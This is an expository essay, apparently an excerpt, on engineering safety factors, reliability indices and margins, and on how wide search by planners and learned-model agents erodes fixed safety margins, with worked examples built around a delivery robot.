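A safety factor on a beam can protect against loads the engineer never thought of, because the extra strength is physical and resists any load that acts on the beam. It does not protect against a failure that bypasses the beam, such as a sliding foundation. A factor on a robot's incident count adds no such physical reserve, but a factor on its stopping distance does. A robot that always keeps twice the distance it needs can stop for an obstacle its designers never listed, as long as it detects that something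 is there. A designer worried about unlisted hazards therefore gets more from a factor on speed or distance than from the same factor on estimated cost.

### From one factor to several

Under the older method, *permissible-stress design*, an engineer calculates the stress in each part under everyday loads and checks that it stays below the material's strength divided by a single safety factor. *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014) summarises how British standards reduced the safety factor from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 in Eurocode 3, the European steel standard that replaced the older codes in 2010.

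Better knowledge accounts for much of the fall in safety factors. Steelmakers learned to produce more uniform steel, and plasticity theory, which entered the standards in 1959, let designers use more of its strength. But British engineers also lowered the factors during the Second World War to save scarce materials, and a shortage doesn't show that the old factors were too high.

The newer method, *limit-state design*, checks separately for each condition the structure must not reach, such as collapsing or sagging too far to be usable. It also replaces the single factor with several *partial factors*, one for each uncertainty. Suppose a floor weighs 60 units and the people and furniture on it weigh up to 40. An engineer might multiply the first by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, since the weight of a crowd is harder to predict than the weight of concrete, which gives a design load of 136. If the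 beam's strength is 150 and the engineer divides it by 1.1 to allow for imperfect steel, the design strength is 136.4, so the beam just passes. *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues, 2018) reports that structures became 15% lighter when Canada changed its code to limit states.

The robot's operator could use partial factors too. Suppose a bumper sensor counts kerb strikes to within a factor of 1.2, while the operator hears about damaged gardens only from complaints and may underestimate them by a factor of 3. The constraint becomes

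1.2 × kerb strikes + 3 × damaged gardens ≤ 100

The robot may now plan for 50 kerb strikes and 13 damaged gardens, or 63 incidents in all. A single factor would have to be 3 to cover both errors, which would limit the robot to 33 incidents. Partial factors also give the robot an incentive to avoid the harm that its operator measures badly, because a damaged garden now uses 2.5 times as much of the budget as a kerb strike.

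### The reliability index

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing. Su (1961), in *Philosophical Aspects of Structural Design*, argued for this reason that statistics should determine the factor. The usual tool is the *reliability index*, written β, which compares the average gap between strength and load with the uncertainty in that gap:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_strength² + σ_load²)

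The two σ terms are the standard deviations of strength and load, and the formula applies when the two vary independently. For example, a beam might have a strength with mean 150 and standard deviation 15, and a load with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The mean gap is 50 and its standard deviation is √(225 + 400) = 25, so the index is 2. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the load has a 2.3% probability of exceeding the strength.

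If better steel and better load records halve both standard deviations, the index rises to 4 and the probability of failure falls to about 0.003%, some 700 times lower. The safety factor is still 1.5 because it is calculated from the means. An engineer content with the original 2.3% could instead use a weaker beam with a mean strength of 125, which would lower the factor to 1.25 without changing the risk.

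For the robot, the limit is an exact number, so only the cost is uncertain. Requiring an index of at least β gives

estimated cost + β × σ ≤ d

This is an additive margin that shrinks as the estimate improves, like the pessimistic costs that Liu and colleagues used for learning agents. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 incidents, an index of 2 lets the robot plan for 80 incidents. If the operator halves the standard deviation with a better detector, the robot can plan for 90 at the same index. A fixed factor of 1.25 would keep it at 80 either way, so the better detector would reduce the risk instead of allowing more deliveries.

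Design codes build on this idea so that not every engineer has to do the statistics. *Safety Standards of Flood Defenses* (Vrijling, Schweckendiek and Kanning, 2011) explains that codes such as the Eurocode assign target reliabilities to classes of structure. Vrijling et al. derive the partial factors for flood defences from a wider analysis of flood risk and maintain that the resulting numbers are "far from arbitrary".

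### Should probabilities replace the factors?

The argument for replacing safety factors is that they don't show the probability of failure, which is what the designer most wants to know. A factor of 1.5 can correspond to a failure probability of 2.3% or 0.003%. An operator also can't use a factor to decide whether to spend the next pound on stronger beams or more frequent inspections. Hansson quotes the engineer T. L. Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that design by reliability was much more reasonable in theory, but that safety factors would dominate "for a period" because the data on loads and materials were missing.

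An index of 4 describes an event four standard deviations from the mean, and engineers rarely have enough measurements to know how a distribution behaves that far out. Hansson points out that experimental data are often not enough to determine which of two standard curves fits the strength of a material. The curves nearly coincide in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails, where failures occur.

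More data could in principle fix that. Hansson's deeper objection concerns the last three items on his list, which are all errors in the theory or in how engineers apply it. He relies on decision theory's distinction between *risk*, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and *uncertainty*. A decision-maker under uncertainty doesn't know the probabilities, or knows them too vaguely, and may not even know what could happen. Human reactions to a new design are often uncertain in this sense. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, using up part of the safety the brakes were supposed to add.

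Hansson's main example is a ship that is practically unsinkable according to a risk analysis. Lifeboats on such a ship would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, so according to the analysis they should be left off. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

Suppose a structure has a calculated failure probability of 0.003%, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a mistake so serious that the true probability is 50%. The possibility of that mistake adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure probability, more than 16 times the calculated figure. A defender of probabilistic design can reply that the engineer should include this in the estimate, but the one in 1,000 is a guess, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

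The difficulty also affects safety factors. Choosing a factor of 2 over a factor of 3 requires some idea of how large the unknown errors are likely to be. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell make the more modest claim that safety-factor rules are methods for reaching a decision, not criteria for whether the decision is right. They think people use the rules because the rules are simple and a decision often can't wait. The ship example is also better support for separate safeguards than for safety factors, because lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship, while a hull twice as strong helps only if the hull would otherwise have failed.

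Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, place safety factors among 24 principles from the engineering literature, which they sort into four groups: designs that remove a hazard, safety reserves, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. They argue that many of these principles are easier to understand as protection against uncertainty as well as risk.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but in most applications not for producing an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors still indispensable for dangers that no one can assign a meaningful probability. Engineering practice seems consistent with this view. Vrouwenvelder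 (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that a Bayesian analysis, which treats uncertain knowledge as probability, should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still add separate measures such as designing for robustness.

The robot's operator could also combine the two by adding the statistical margin and then multiplying the total by the safety factor. With a standard deviation of 10, an index of 2 and a factor of 1.25, the robot stops at an estimated 60 incidents and earns about 155. The statistical margin covers the scatter the operator has measured, and the factor leaves some room for errors in that measurement.

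### The O-rings' "safety factor of three"

A safety factor protects a structure only if it compares the structure's strength with the largest load it should be expected to bear. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rubber rings, called O-rings, that were meant to seal these joints. The physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had justified flying with these rings in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident.

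On one of those flights, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep. Officials took the ratio and asserted "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because its design did not allow for any cracks. Likewise, the designers of the O-rings had not meant them to erode. The erosion varied between flights and between joints, and nobody fully understood why. The officials had divided the ring's strength by the damage that had occurred rather than the worst damage that could occur. An operator who divided the robot's limit of 100 by the 33 incidents in last month's log would make the same mistake.

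NASA's mathematical model of the erosion came from fitting a curve to data. Some points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half, so Feynman concluded that this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising. Such a doubling would use up most of the supposed factor of three, since anything else that increased the erosion by half would take it to a full radius. The strength of the gas stream, which depended on holes in the putty around the joint, was also unpredictable.

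NASA gradually gave up the safety factor on the shuttle's main engines. Its original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, including turbine blades in the fuel pump, and many of these blades cracked. The earliest cracks appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so NASA made that the limit for all such blades.

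With a factor of 2, the limit would have been about 690 seconds. Defenders of the new limit of 1,375 seconds pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900, so 1,375 looked cautious. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The cracks found at 1,375 seconds could also have started at any time after the previous inspection at 1,100, and some later tests did find cracks at 1,150.

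Finally, NASA changed its definition of failure. It had followed the practice of the US aviation regulator, which counts a crack in a blade as a failure, but now it counted only a blade that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe in practice, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken off. He also noted that NASA needed a high limit because *Challenger* was due to fly with an engine that would be very close to that limit by the end of the flight.

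In the formula, the factor k could nominally stay at 2 while NASA left more and more out of the cost that k multiplies. An agent usually cannot redefine its own constraint in this way, but its operators can.

The case favours neither safety factors nor probabilities. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. For booster rockets, Feynman preferred the historical record, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. He criticised NASA for replacing such statistics with "engineering judgment".

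### Steel that buildings do not use

In ordinary buildings, by contrast, Moynihan and Allwood found that engineers leave much of their allowance unused. They collected the designs of 23 British steel-framed buildings, mostly schools, offices and housing, and calculated each beam's *utilisation ratio*, which is the demand on the beam divided by the maximum the design standard permits. The standard already includes safety factors, so a ratio below 1 means the beam has spare capacity beyond them.

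Across 10,130 beams, the ratio averaged 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. About twice as many beams had a ratio below 0.2 as above 0.8. Moynihan and Allwood estimated that up to 46% of the beams' mass was unnecessary under the standard. Steel beams come in fixed sizes, so not every beam can reach a ratio of 1, but the researchers calculated that an average of 0.9 was achievable and would save 36%.

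These figures probably overstate the slack somewhat. The study left out beams whose calculated ratio was above 1, assuming that engineers later replaced them with stronger ones, and many of the replacements would have been near their limits. It also left out vibration, which determined beam sizes in large parts of three buildings. But Dunant and colleagues found much the same pattern in the floors of 27 other building designs, where 36% of the steel was unused.

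The two groups disagree about the reason. Moynihan and Allwood attribute most of it to *rationalisation*, in which engineers size a beam for the most heavily loaded position and then use the same beam elsewhere to save labour. The five most common beam sizes made up about three-quarters of the beams in a typical building, and several of the engineers they interviewed said they repeated sizes to save money or time. In 1960 the labour to fabricate a steel frame cost about as much as the material, and by 1990 it cost nearly three times as much as the material.

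Dunant and colleagues tested whether repetition caused the slack. If it did, buildings with more uniform beams should waste less steel, since one size would suit more of them. They tried four measures of uniformity and found no relationship with utilisation. Fabricators also told them that the discount for ordering identical beams was small. They did find that the number of beams dropped sharply above a utilisation ratio of 0.8. They concluded that engineers design defensively, partly for safety and partly because a client may change the requirements after the engineer has chosen the beams. A beam at 0.8 can take 25% more load before it reaches the limit of 1.

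That explains a reserve of a fifth better than it explains beams loaded to only 0.2 of their capacity. Some of those beams tie the frame together and are designed to carry little load. Others are most likely oversized because nobody thought it worth the effort to look for a lighter one.

Moynihan and Allwood say that the extra steel does not make buildings safer. It would help if an unforeseen load fell on a beam with spare capacity. But if the load on a whole floor rises, the most heavily used beams reach their limits first, and the spare capacity in the others may not help them. A designer trying to add safety would distribute the same steel differently.

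An automated optimiser would probably have left less of this slack. In the study by Dunant and colleagues, beams that engineers designed by hand, or probably by hand, had a mean ratio of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for those designed with software that models the whole frame. Software may not account for the entire difference, because all the buildings in the software group were educational and most were recent. Still, a program can quickly compare every available size for every beam, which removes one of the main reasons for stopping early.

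The software users also stopped well short of 1, at 0.76, and Dunant and colleagues suspect that this reflects the designers' goals. A program that minimised steel under the standard would choose the lightest beam that passed each check. The next size down has on average 85% of a beam's capacity, so most ratios would end up between 0.85 and 1. The remaining slack would come only from gaps between sizes in the catalogue, like the slack of the robot that had to choose among three routes. A program that minimised the combined cost of steel and labour would repeat some sizes and leave more slack, but only where the labour saved was worth more than the extra steel.

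The engineers could keep their reserve against late changes by capping utilisation at 0.8, which amounts to an additional safety factor of 1.25. The program would then design up to 0.8 wherever the catalogue allowed, including for beams that a person would have left at 0.3. Dunant and colleagues recommend finding out how often the reserve has saved engineers from redesigning a building, since the reserve accounts for at least 20% of the steel in the frames.

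## How wider search defeats a fixed margin

A program that compares every available beam leaves less slack than an engineer who stops searching early. It also has more chances to find a beam that looks adequate only because somebody underestimated its load. A fixed margin or safety factor allows for an error of a certain size, but the largest error tends to grow with the number of estimates. An optimiser is also especially likely to pick an option whose estimate has a large error.

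### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the gap is about 2, according to the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which takes the figure from an AI textbook.

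The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then rarely decide the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction showing that it shrinks more slowly than they first reported, after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At that distance the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, so the estimate can be inflated even when the choice is usually right.

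Costs work the same way in reverse. In a comment on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, a reader points out that the lowest bidder for a job has probably underestimated its cost.

### Plans that pass because someone underestimated their cost

A limit on estimated cost makes this worse. An option with an inflated value still has to beat every other estimate, but a plan with an underestimated cost only has to get under the limit, and then it competes on reward. When the limit binds, some plans whose true cost is above it earn more than any plan whose true cost is below it. If underestimation gets any of these plans under the limit, an agent that maximises reward will choose one of them.

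Suppose the delivery robot's planner considers 1,000 fast plans, each of which would cause 110 incidents per million trips. The limit is 100, and each estimate of this rate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5. A fast plan earns about 210, compared with 200 for the best plan that respects the limit. A fast plan passes only if its estimate is at least 10 too low, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. About 23 of the 1,000 plans will pass, and the chance that none does is roughly one in ten billion. Although the 1,000 estimates are right on average, every estimate that passes is at least 10 too low.

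With a margin of 10, the effective limit is 90, and a fast plan needs an error of four standard deviations. That happens to about one plan in 32,000, so the chance that any of the 1,000 passes is about 3%. If the planner considers a million plans, about 32 pass, and the robot is again almost certain to find one:

| Fast plans considered | Chance that at least one passes, no margin | Same, margin of 10 | Margin that keeps the chance at 3% |
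|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.3% | 7 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3% | 10 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 27% | 13 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 96% | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 17 |

The margin makes a fast plan less likely to pass but does not reduce the harm when one does. The robot still causes 110 incidents, while the operator's estimate is at most 90.

The number of plans the robot considers can grow without anyone deciding to take more risk, either because its computer gets faster or because time passes. If the robot draws 1,000 new fast plans every day, with new errors, it will have considered 100,000 after 100 days and will probably have used at least one that should not have passed.

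Reinforcement learning training is also a search, although there is no list of plans to count. Each update moves the policy towards behaviour with more predicted reward and an acceptable predicted cost. If the predictor underestimates the cost of some high-reward behaviour, the updates push the policy towards it, and longer training against the same predictor gives the policy more chances to reach it.

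### How fast the largest error grows

For N independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the largest is roughly

σ × √(2 ln N)

With σ = 5, the formula gives 18.6 for 1,000 plans and 26.3 for a million. The exact averages are slightly lower, about 16 and 24. So a search through a million fast plans typically finds one that seems to cause only 86 incidents.

The necessary margin grows slowly as the search widens. A search a thousand times as wide raises it from 10 to 17, which lowers the robot's reward by about 7 units. An operator who was sure that the errors were independent and Gaussian could accept that loss, but the result changes a great deal if the errors are dependent or non-Gaussian.

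Shared errors make a wide search less dangerous. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the detector and affects every plan equally, and the other half is specific to each plan. With a margin of 10, the chance that at least one fast plan passes is about 1% for 1,000 plans and 22% for a million. If the entire error is shared, the chance stays at one in 32,000 no matter how many plans the robot considers. But if a shared error is large enough, all the fast plans pass, and the operator cannot find the mistake by comparing them.

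A wider search is far more dangerous with *heavy-tailed errors*, which are usually small but occasionally enormous. Under one standard model for them, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, an estimate is about 100 times as likely to be at least 20 too low as under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 5. With a margin of 10, the chance that at least one of 1,000 fast plans passes is then about 95%. Reducing that chance to 3% would take a margin of 84, which leaves the robot only 16 incidents. The largest error grows as the cube root of the number of plans, so searching a thousand times as many makes it ten times as large. For a million plans, no margin smaller than the whole limit would be enough.

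Learned cost predictors may well have errors like this. A neural network can be accurate in situations that resemble its training data and badly wrong in others, and searching for higher reward does not keep a planner in the familiar ones.

A correct disturbance bound in robust control avoids this problem because a tube that covers every possible disturbance protects every plan, however many the controller compares. Safety factors do not avoid it because, for a given limit, a safety factor is equivalent to a fixed margin. If the limit is 100, a factor of 1.11 and a margin of 10 both allow plans with predicted values up to about 90.

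### What happens when planners use imperfect models

In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of error affect their planner, TierCEM. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, which draws random candidate plans, keeps the best few, draws new candidates similar to those, and repeats. TierCEM also ranks the constraints by priority and gives up the least important one when no plan satisfies them all.

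In one experiment, a simulated body had to reach a goal without hitting a disc or leaving a square workspace. The researchers varied what the planner was told about its distance from these boundaries, and ran each version five times:

| What the planner used | Reached the goal? | Smallest distance from the disc |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | yes | −0.85 (went through it) |
| Exact distances | yes | 0.67 |
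| A neural network's predictions | yes | 0.68 |
| A network trained on only half the workspace | no | 0.61 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | no | 1.00 |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in the predicted speed | yes | −0.27 (hit it in some runs) |

Errors in the distances made the planner too conservative, while the error in the speed made it underestimate the risk, and it broke constraints in three of the five runs.

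The result for random noise seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, since the planner could search thousands of candidates for a lucky error. The likely explanation is that TierCEM scores a plan by its *worst* step. If each of eight steps has its own random error, the lowest of the eight readings is on average 1.4 standard deviations too low, so safe plans look dangerous. A plan that cuts through the disc for four steps would look safe only if all four had lucky errors. If each error has a probability of 2.3%, that happens in about one in 3.7 million such plans. A budget on total cost lacks this protection, because one large underestimate can offset any number of incidents in the total.

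The network trained on half the workspace made the planner cautious for a different reason. Its training data didn't include the area around the goal, and the network happened to predict danger there. If it had predicted safety, the planner would have gone ahead.

The speed error was shared, affecting every candidate in a similar way. It did harm even without selection, so a narrower search would not have helped. The experiment shows that the type of error matters, but five runs per version are too few to estimate how often each type leads to violations.

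Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also ran planners on a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block to a goal past a forbidden disc that partly blocks a lane. They compared an exact simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change, and trained a second network to recognise violations in those predictions. The results below are averages over 20 runs:

| Planner | Time in the forbidden disc: exact simulator | Time in the forbidden disc: learned models | Final distance from goal (pixels): exact simulator | Final distance from goal (pixels): learned models |
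|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, with progress first and the disc second | 0.5% | 10.4% | 21 | 58 |
| Planner that weighs progress against all constraints | 19.5% | 34.8% | 17 | 22 |
| Planner that puts all constraints before progress | 0.4% | 0.4% | 21 | 105 |

The second network separated safe from unsafe situations well, but both planners that required progress spent much more time in the disc when they used learned models. The planner that put the constraints first avoided the disc but left the block far from the goal.

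This pattern is expected if planners exploit errors in learned cost models, but ordinary prediction errors could also produce it. The settings also differed, since the planners drew 1,200 candidates per round with the exact simulator and 300 with the learned models. A direct test would increase the number of candidates while keeping the learned models fixed, and measure whether violations increase.

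### Scaling the margin to the uncertainty

A fixed margin is the same size for plans the robot knows well and plans it has barely tried. Suppose the limit is 100 incidents, the margin is 10, and the robot's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 for familiar streets and 10 for unfamiliar ones. A plan that really causes 110 incidents will pass only if its estimate is at least 20 too low. That is an error of ten standard deviations on familiar streets, which will practically never happen, but only two on unfamiliar streets. Nearly all the plans that wrongly pass will therefore use unfamiliar streets.

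The designer can instead set the margin at β times each plan's own standard deviation σ, as with the reliability index. With β = 4, the margin is 8 on familiar streets and 40 on unfamiliar ones. The robot can plan for up to 92 incidents where its estimates are good, which is more than the fixed margin allowed. A plan for unfamiliar streets that would really cause 110 incidents now passes only if its estimate is too low by at least five standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

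β still has to grow with the search. To keep the chance that *any* plan above the limit passes at no more than 3%, each of N plans may have at most a 3%/N chance. That requires a β of about 4.0 for 1,000 plans and 5.4 for a million.

The method assumes that σ is accurate for every plan the search considers. A network that is overconfident about unfamiliar streets gives a small σ where the operator needs a large one. Searching for plans that pass also favours those whose σ is too small, so the optimizer's curse affects the uncertainty estimate as well as the cost estimate.

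Some methods adjust β according to results. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes one for systems that try options one at a time and are allowed to break a constraint in a small share of cases, such as 1%. A running score rises after each violation and falls slightly after each step without one. β is about 1.96 at a score of 0.95, 0.67 at a score of 0.5, and zero at a score of zero or less, so the margin disappears after a long run without violations. Like a learned multiplier, the rule relaxes the margin when allowance goes unused, so it controls the violation rate but does not leave lasting slack. It also assumes that the system can detect every violation.

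### Checking the chosen plan again

The operator can also keep the fixed margin and test the winning plan with new data. Suppose the robot has searched a million plans and chosen one that really causes 110 incidents. A new test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. In that test, the plan has a 2.3% chance of passing a limit of 100 and a one in 32,000 chance of passing a limit of 90. The size of the original search does not affect these chances, because the new error did not influence the choice.

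This works only if the new error is independent. Running the plan again through the same simulator would repeat the mistake that made it look safe. The operator must also count the tests. If the robot offers another fast plan whenever one fails, testing becomes part of the search. With a limit of 100, the chance that a bad plan has passed reaches 50% after about 30 attempts.

Statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate whichever option did best in a study. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out that conventional estimates of the winner's performance are biased and conventional confidence intervals are unreliable, and they develop corrected intervals. In *cross-fitting*, the analyst chooses an option with one part of the data, evaluates it with the rest, then swaps the parts and combines the results. This makes better use of limited data than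 setting half of it aside. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that cross-fitting does best when the options are similar, while methods that repeatedly resample the data often have lower errors when the differences are moderate.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which needs no new data and combines each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose experience shows that fast plans cause 110 incidents on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the estimate for one of them is 90 and its error also has a standard deviation of 5, the adjusted estimate is 100, halfway between the two, and the plan would fail a limit of 90. The adjustment is the same however many plans the robot considered, because it already accounts for how unusual an estimate of 90 is for a fast plan. But the prior knowledge has to be right. An operator who wrongly believed that fast plans averaged 90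 incidents would leave the estimate at 90 and approve the plan.

### When a new margin changes the errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from recorded errors without assuming they are Gaussian. For example, an operator might run the robot 200 times and record how far off the model's prediction was in each run. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 181st smallest error. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the other 200, its error has at least a 90% chance of staying within the margin.

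When conditions have changed in a known way, the operator can sometimes correct for it by giving some records more weight. Avery and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial that moves to a hospital with older patients. Researchers who know the ages at both hospitals can give the older patients' records more weight, but they can correct only for differences they can measure.

A new margin is harder to allow for, because it changes what the agent does and therefore which errors occur. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The system must keep its position x at or above zero, but its model wrongly predicts that positive commands raise x, when they actually lower it. During calibration, the controller gives only small negative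 commands, so x rises and every run is safe. The recorded errors are large, so the new controller adds a large margin. To meet that margin, it gives large positive commands, which drive x below zero. With the numbers in the paper, the new controller leaves the safe region from almost every starting point, and the real error exceeds the margin every time.

Their solution adds a second term to the margin:

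new margin ≥ calibrated error + largest possible change in the error under the new policy

The second term depends on the new margin, since a larger change in the margin changes the behaviour more. If the error can change by at most κ for each unit of change in the margin, the smallest sufficient margin is the calibrated error plus κ times the size of the change. Suppose the current margin is 10 and κ = 0.3. If the calibrated error is 12, the new margin must be 12.9, which is the measured 12 plus 0.3 × 2.9 for the change in behaviour. If the calibrated error is only 8, the margin can fall to 8.5. When κ is 1 or more and the current margin is too small, there is no solution, because raising the margin can increase the error by at least as much.

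The guarantee assumes that calibration runs are independent, that starting conditions keep the same distribution, and that the system and its controller respond smoothly to small changes. The designer also needs a valid bound on how strongly they respond. The paper's theoretical bound grows exponentially with run length, so the margin may become too large to use for long runs. The proof that the margin settles requires κ below 1/3.

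Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the margin was meant to cover the real error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating after every change raised coverage to 87.2%, and also including the added term raised it to 99.8%. The first two margins missed the target, but the robot hit no obstacles with any of the three. On a second task, balancing a pendulum, a margin calibrated once worked well.

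Conditions can also change while the policy stays the same. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin and meals, each on a single simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes. On patients they had not seen, seven of the eight kept blood sugar in the healthy range for 8 to 13 percentage points less of the time, and the eighth did badly on both the training patients and the new ones. The researchers then added a shield, which forecasts the effects of several possible actions and discourages any forecast to take blood sugar below 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. With the shield, time in range rose by about 14 points for the two algorithms that gained most, both on type 2 patients with insulin pumps, but some others gained almost nothing.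 Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin is enough if the forecast for any given action is unlikely to be more than 10 too high. That assumption covers each action separately, but the shield compares several, and the ones it approves are disproportionately those with forecasts that are too high. The real risk among approved actions can therefore be greater than the theorem implies.

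## Rewards for unused risk budget

A margin or a safety factor stops the agent sooner, but the agent still gains nothing by stopping before it has to. A *slack bonus* adds a term to the objective that rewards unused budget, so every extra incident reduces the agent's bonus, even well below the limit. The limit still applies. In the examples below, the delivery robot may never plan for more than 100 incidents per million trips, and the bonus affects only what it does below that number. The shape of the bonus determines how much slack this leaves and for how long.

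### A fixed payment for each unused incident

The simplest bonus pays β units of reward for each unused incident (β is a price here, not the reliability index). The robot then maximises

20√c + β × (100 − c)

One more incident adds 10/√c to the first term and takes β from the second. The robot stops where these two amounts are equal, at c = (10/β)². With β = 2, it causes 25 incidents and collects a reward of 100 plus a bonus of 150. Driving up to the limit would give it a reward of 200 and no bonus.

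A small bonus doesn't change the robot's behaviour. With β = 0.4, the formula gives 625 incidents, which is above the limit of 100, so the robot still uses its whole budget. The bonus only lowers the limit's shadow price from 1 to 0.6. The robot starts to leave some of its budget unused once β exceeds the original shadow price of 1.

The slack disappears again if the reward grows enough. When the best attainable reward doubles to 40√c, the robot stops at c = (20/β)², which is 100 for β = 2. If the reward triples, the formula gives 225, which is above the limit, so only the limit keeps the robot from going higher.

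The objective expands to 20√c − βc + 100β. The last term does not depend on what the robot does, so rewarding each unused incident by β is equivalent to penalizing each incident caused by β. Below the limit, a linear slack bonus is thus an ordinary weighted sum of reward and cost. PPOCost, which ended far below the limit in the *CRAX* experiments, used such a sum. Lagrangian methods also penalize cost, but they keep reducing the penalty weight while there is slack. A slack bonus keeps the weight fixed, so the slack can last.

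### Why slack can jump

With the smooth curve 20√c, a small change in β makes a small change in slack. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the best attainable results instead form a chain of straight segments on a graph of reward against cost, with deterministic policies at the corners. (A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.) *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proves for finite tasks without loops that the expected totals an agent can achieve are exactly the weighted averages of what its deterministic policies achieve. The occupancy measures of Fan and colleagues lead to the same result for discounted totals.

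Suppose the robot can park, which earns nothing, drive carefully, which causes 25 incidents and earns 100, or drive fast, which causes 225 and earns 300. It can also mix these policies. Each of the first 25 incidents brings 4 units of reward, and each later one brings 1. The robot has a budget of 100 incidents and receives a reward of β for each one it doesn't use. With β = 0.99 it uses the whole budget, with β = 1.01 it drops to 25 incidents, and above β = 4 it parks. No value of β makes it settle at 60, because 60 is optimal only at β = 1, where every number of incidents from 25 to 100 gives the same total. If β stays at 1.5 and the rewards for driving double, the unused budget jumps from 75 to zero.

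A robot with more policies has shorter segments and smaller jumps, but similar behaviour appears in experiments. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur with a reward for forward speed and a fixed penalty per unit of motor power. At the highest penalty, the robot stood still. At a third of that penalty, it ran to the end of the course before time was up, at about 1.25 metres per second. Cutting the penalty by another factor of ten left the speed unchanged but raised power use from 775 to 1,656 watts. None of the four penalties tested produced a moderate walk. A straight segment would explain this, but so would a learning failure, since a robot penalised heavily for every movement may never discover how to walk.

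### A payment for staying under a threshold

The operator could instead give the robot a fixed bonus, B, if it causes at most 80 incidents. Stopping at 80 reduces its reward before the bonus from 200 to 178.9, so the robot stops there if B is more than about 21 and otherwise causes 100. It doesn't go below 80, because that wouldn't increase the bonus.

When the bonus works, it has the same effect as a limit of 80. A real limit would hold at any reward, but with the bonus the robot can exceed 80 whenever the reward makes that worthwhile. With B = 30, a 42% rise in reward is enough.

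The outcome also depends on whether the operator bases the bonus on the expected number of incidents or the actual number. If the actual number counts, a robot with an expected count of 80 exceeds the threshold by chance in nearly half of all batches and loses the bonus. A bonus of 30 is then no longer worth pursuing. With a bonus of 60, the robot aims for about 69 incidents, leaving itself a margin of 11 against bad luck.

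### A payment that gets steeper near the limit

A logarithmic bonus has the robot maximise

20√c + μ × ln(100 − c)

where μ sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm falls without bound as c approaches 100, so no finite reward can bring the robot all the way to the limit. Each further incident reduces the bonus by μ/(100 − c). With μ = 45 that is 0.45 for the first incident, 1.25 at 64 incidents and 9 at 95. The robot stops where this charge equals the reward from one more incident, its *marginal reward*, and so

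slack = μ / marginal reward

At 64 incidents the marginal reward is 1.25, and 45/1.25 gives a slack of 36.

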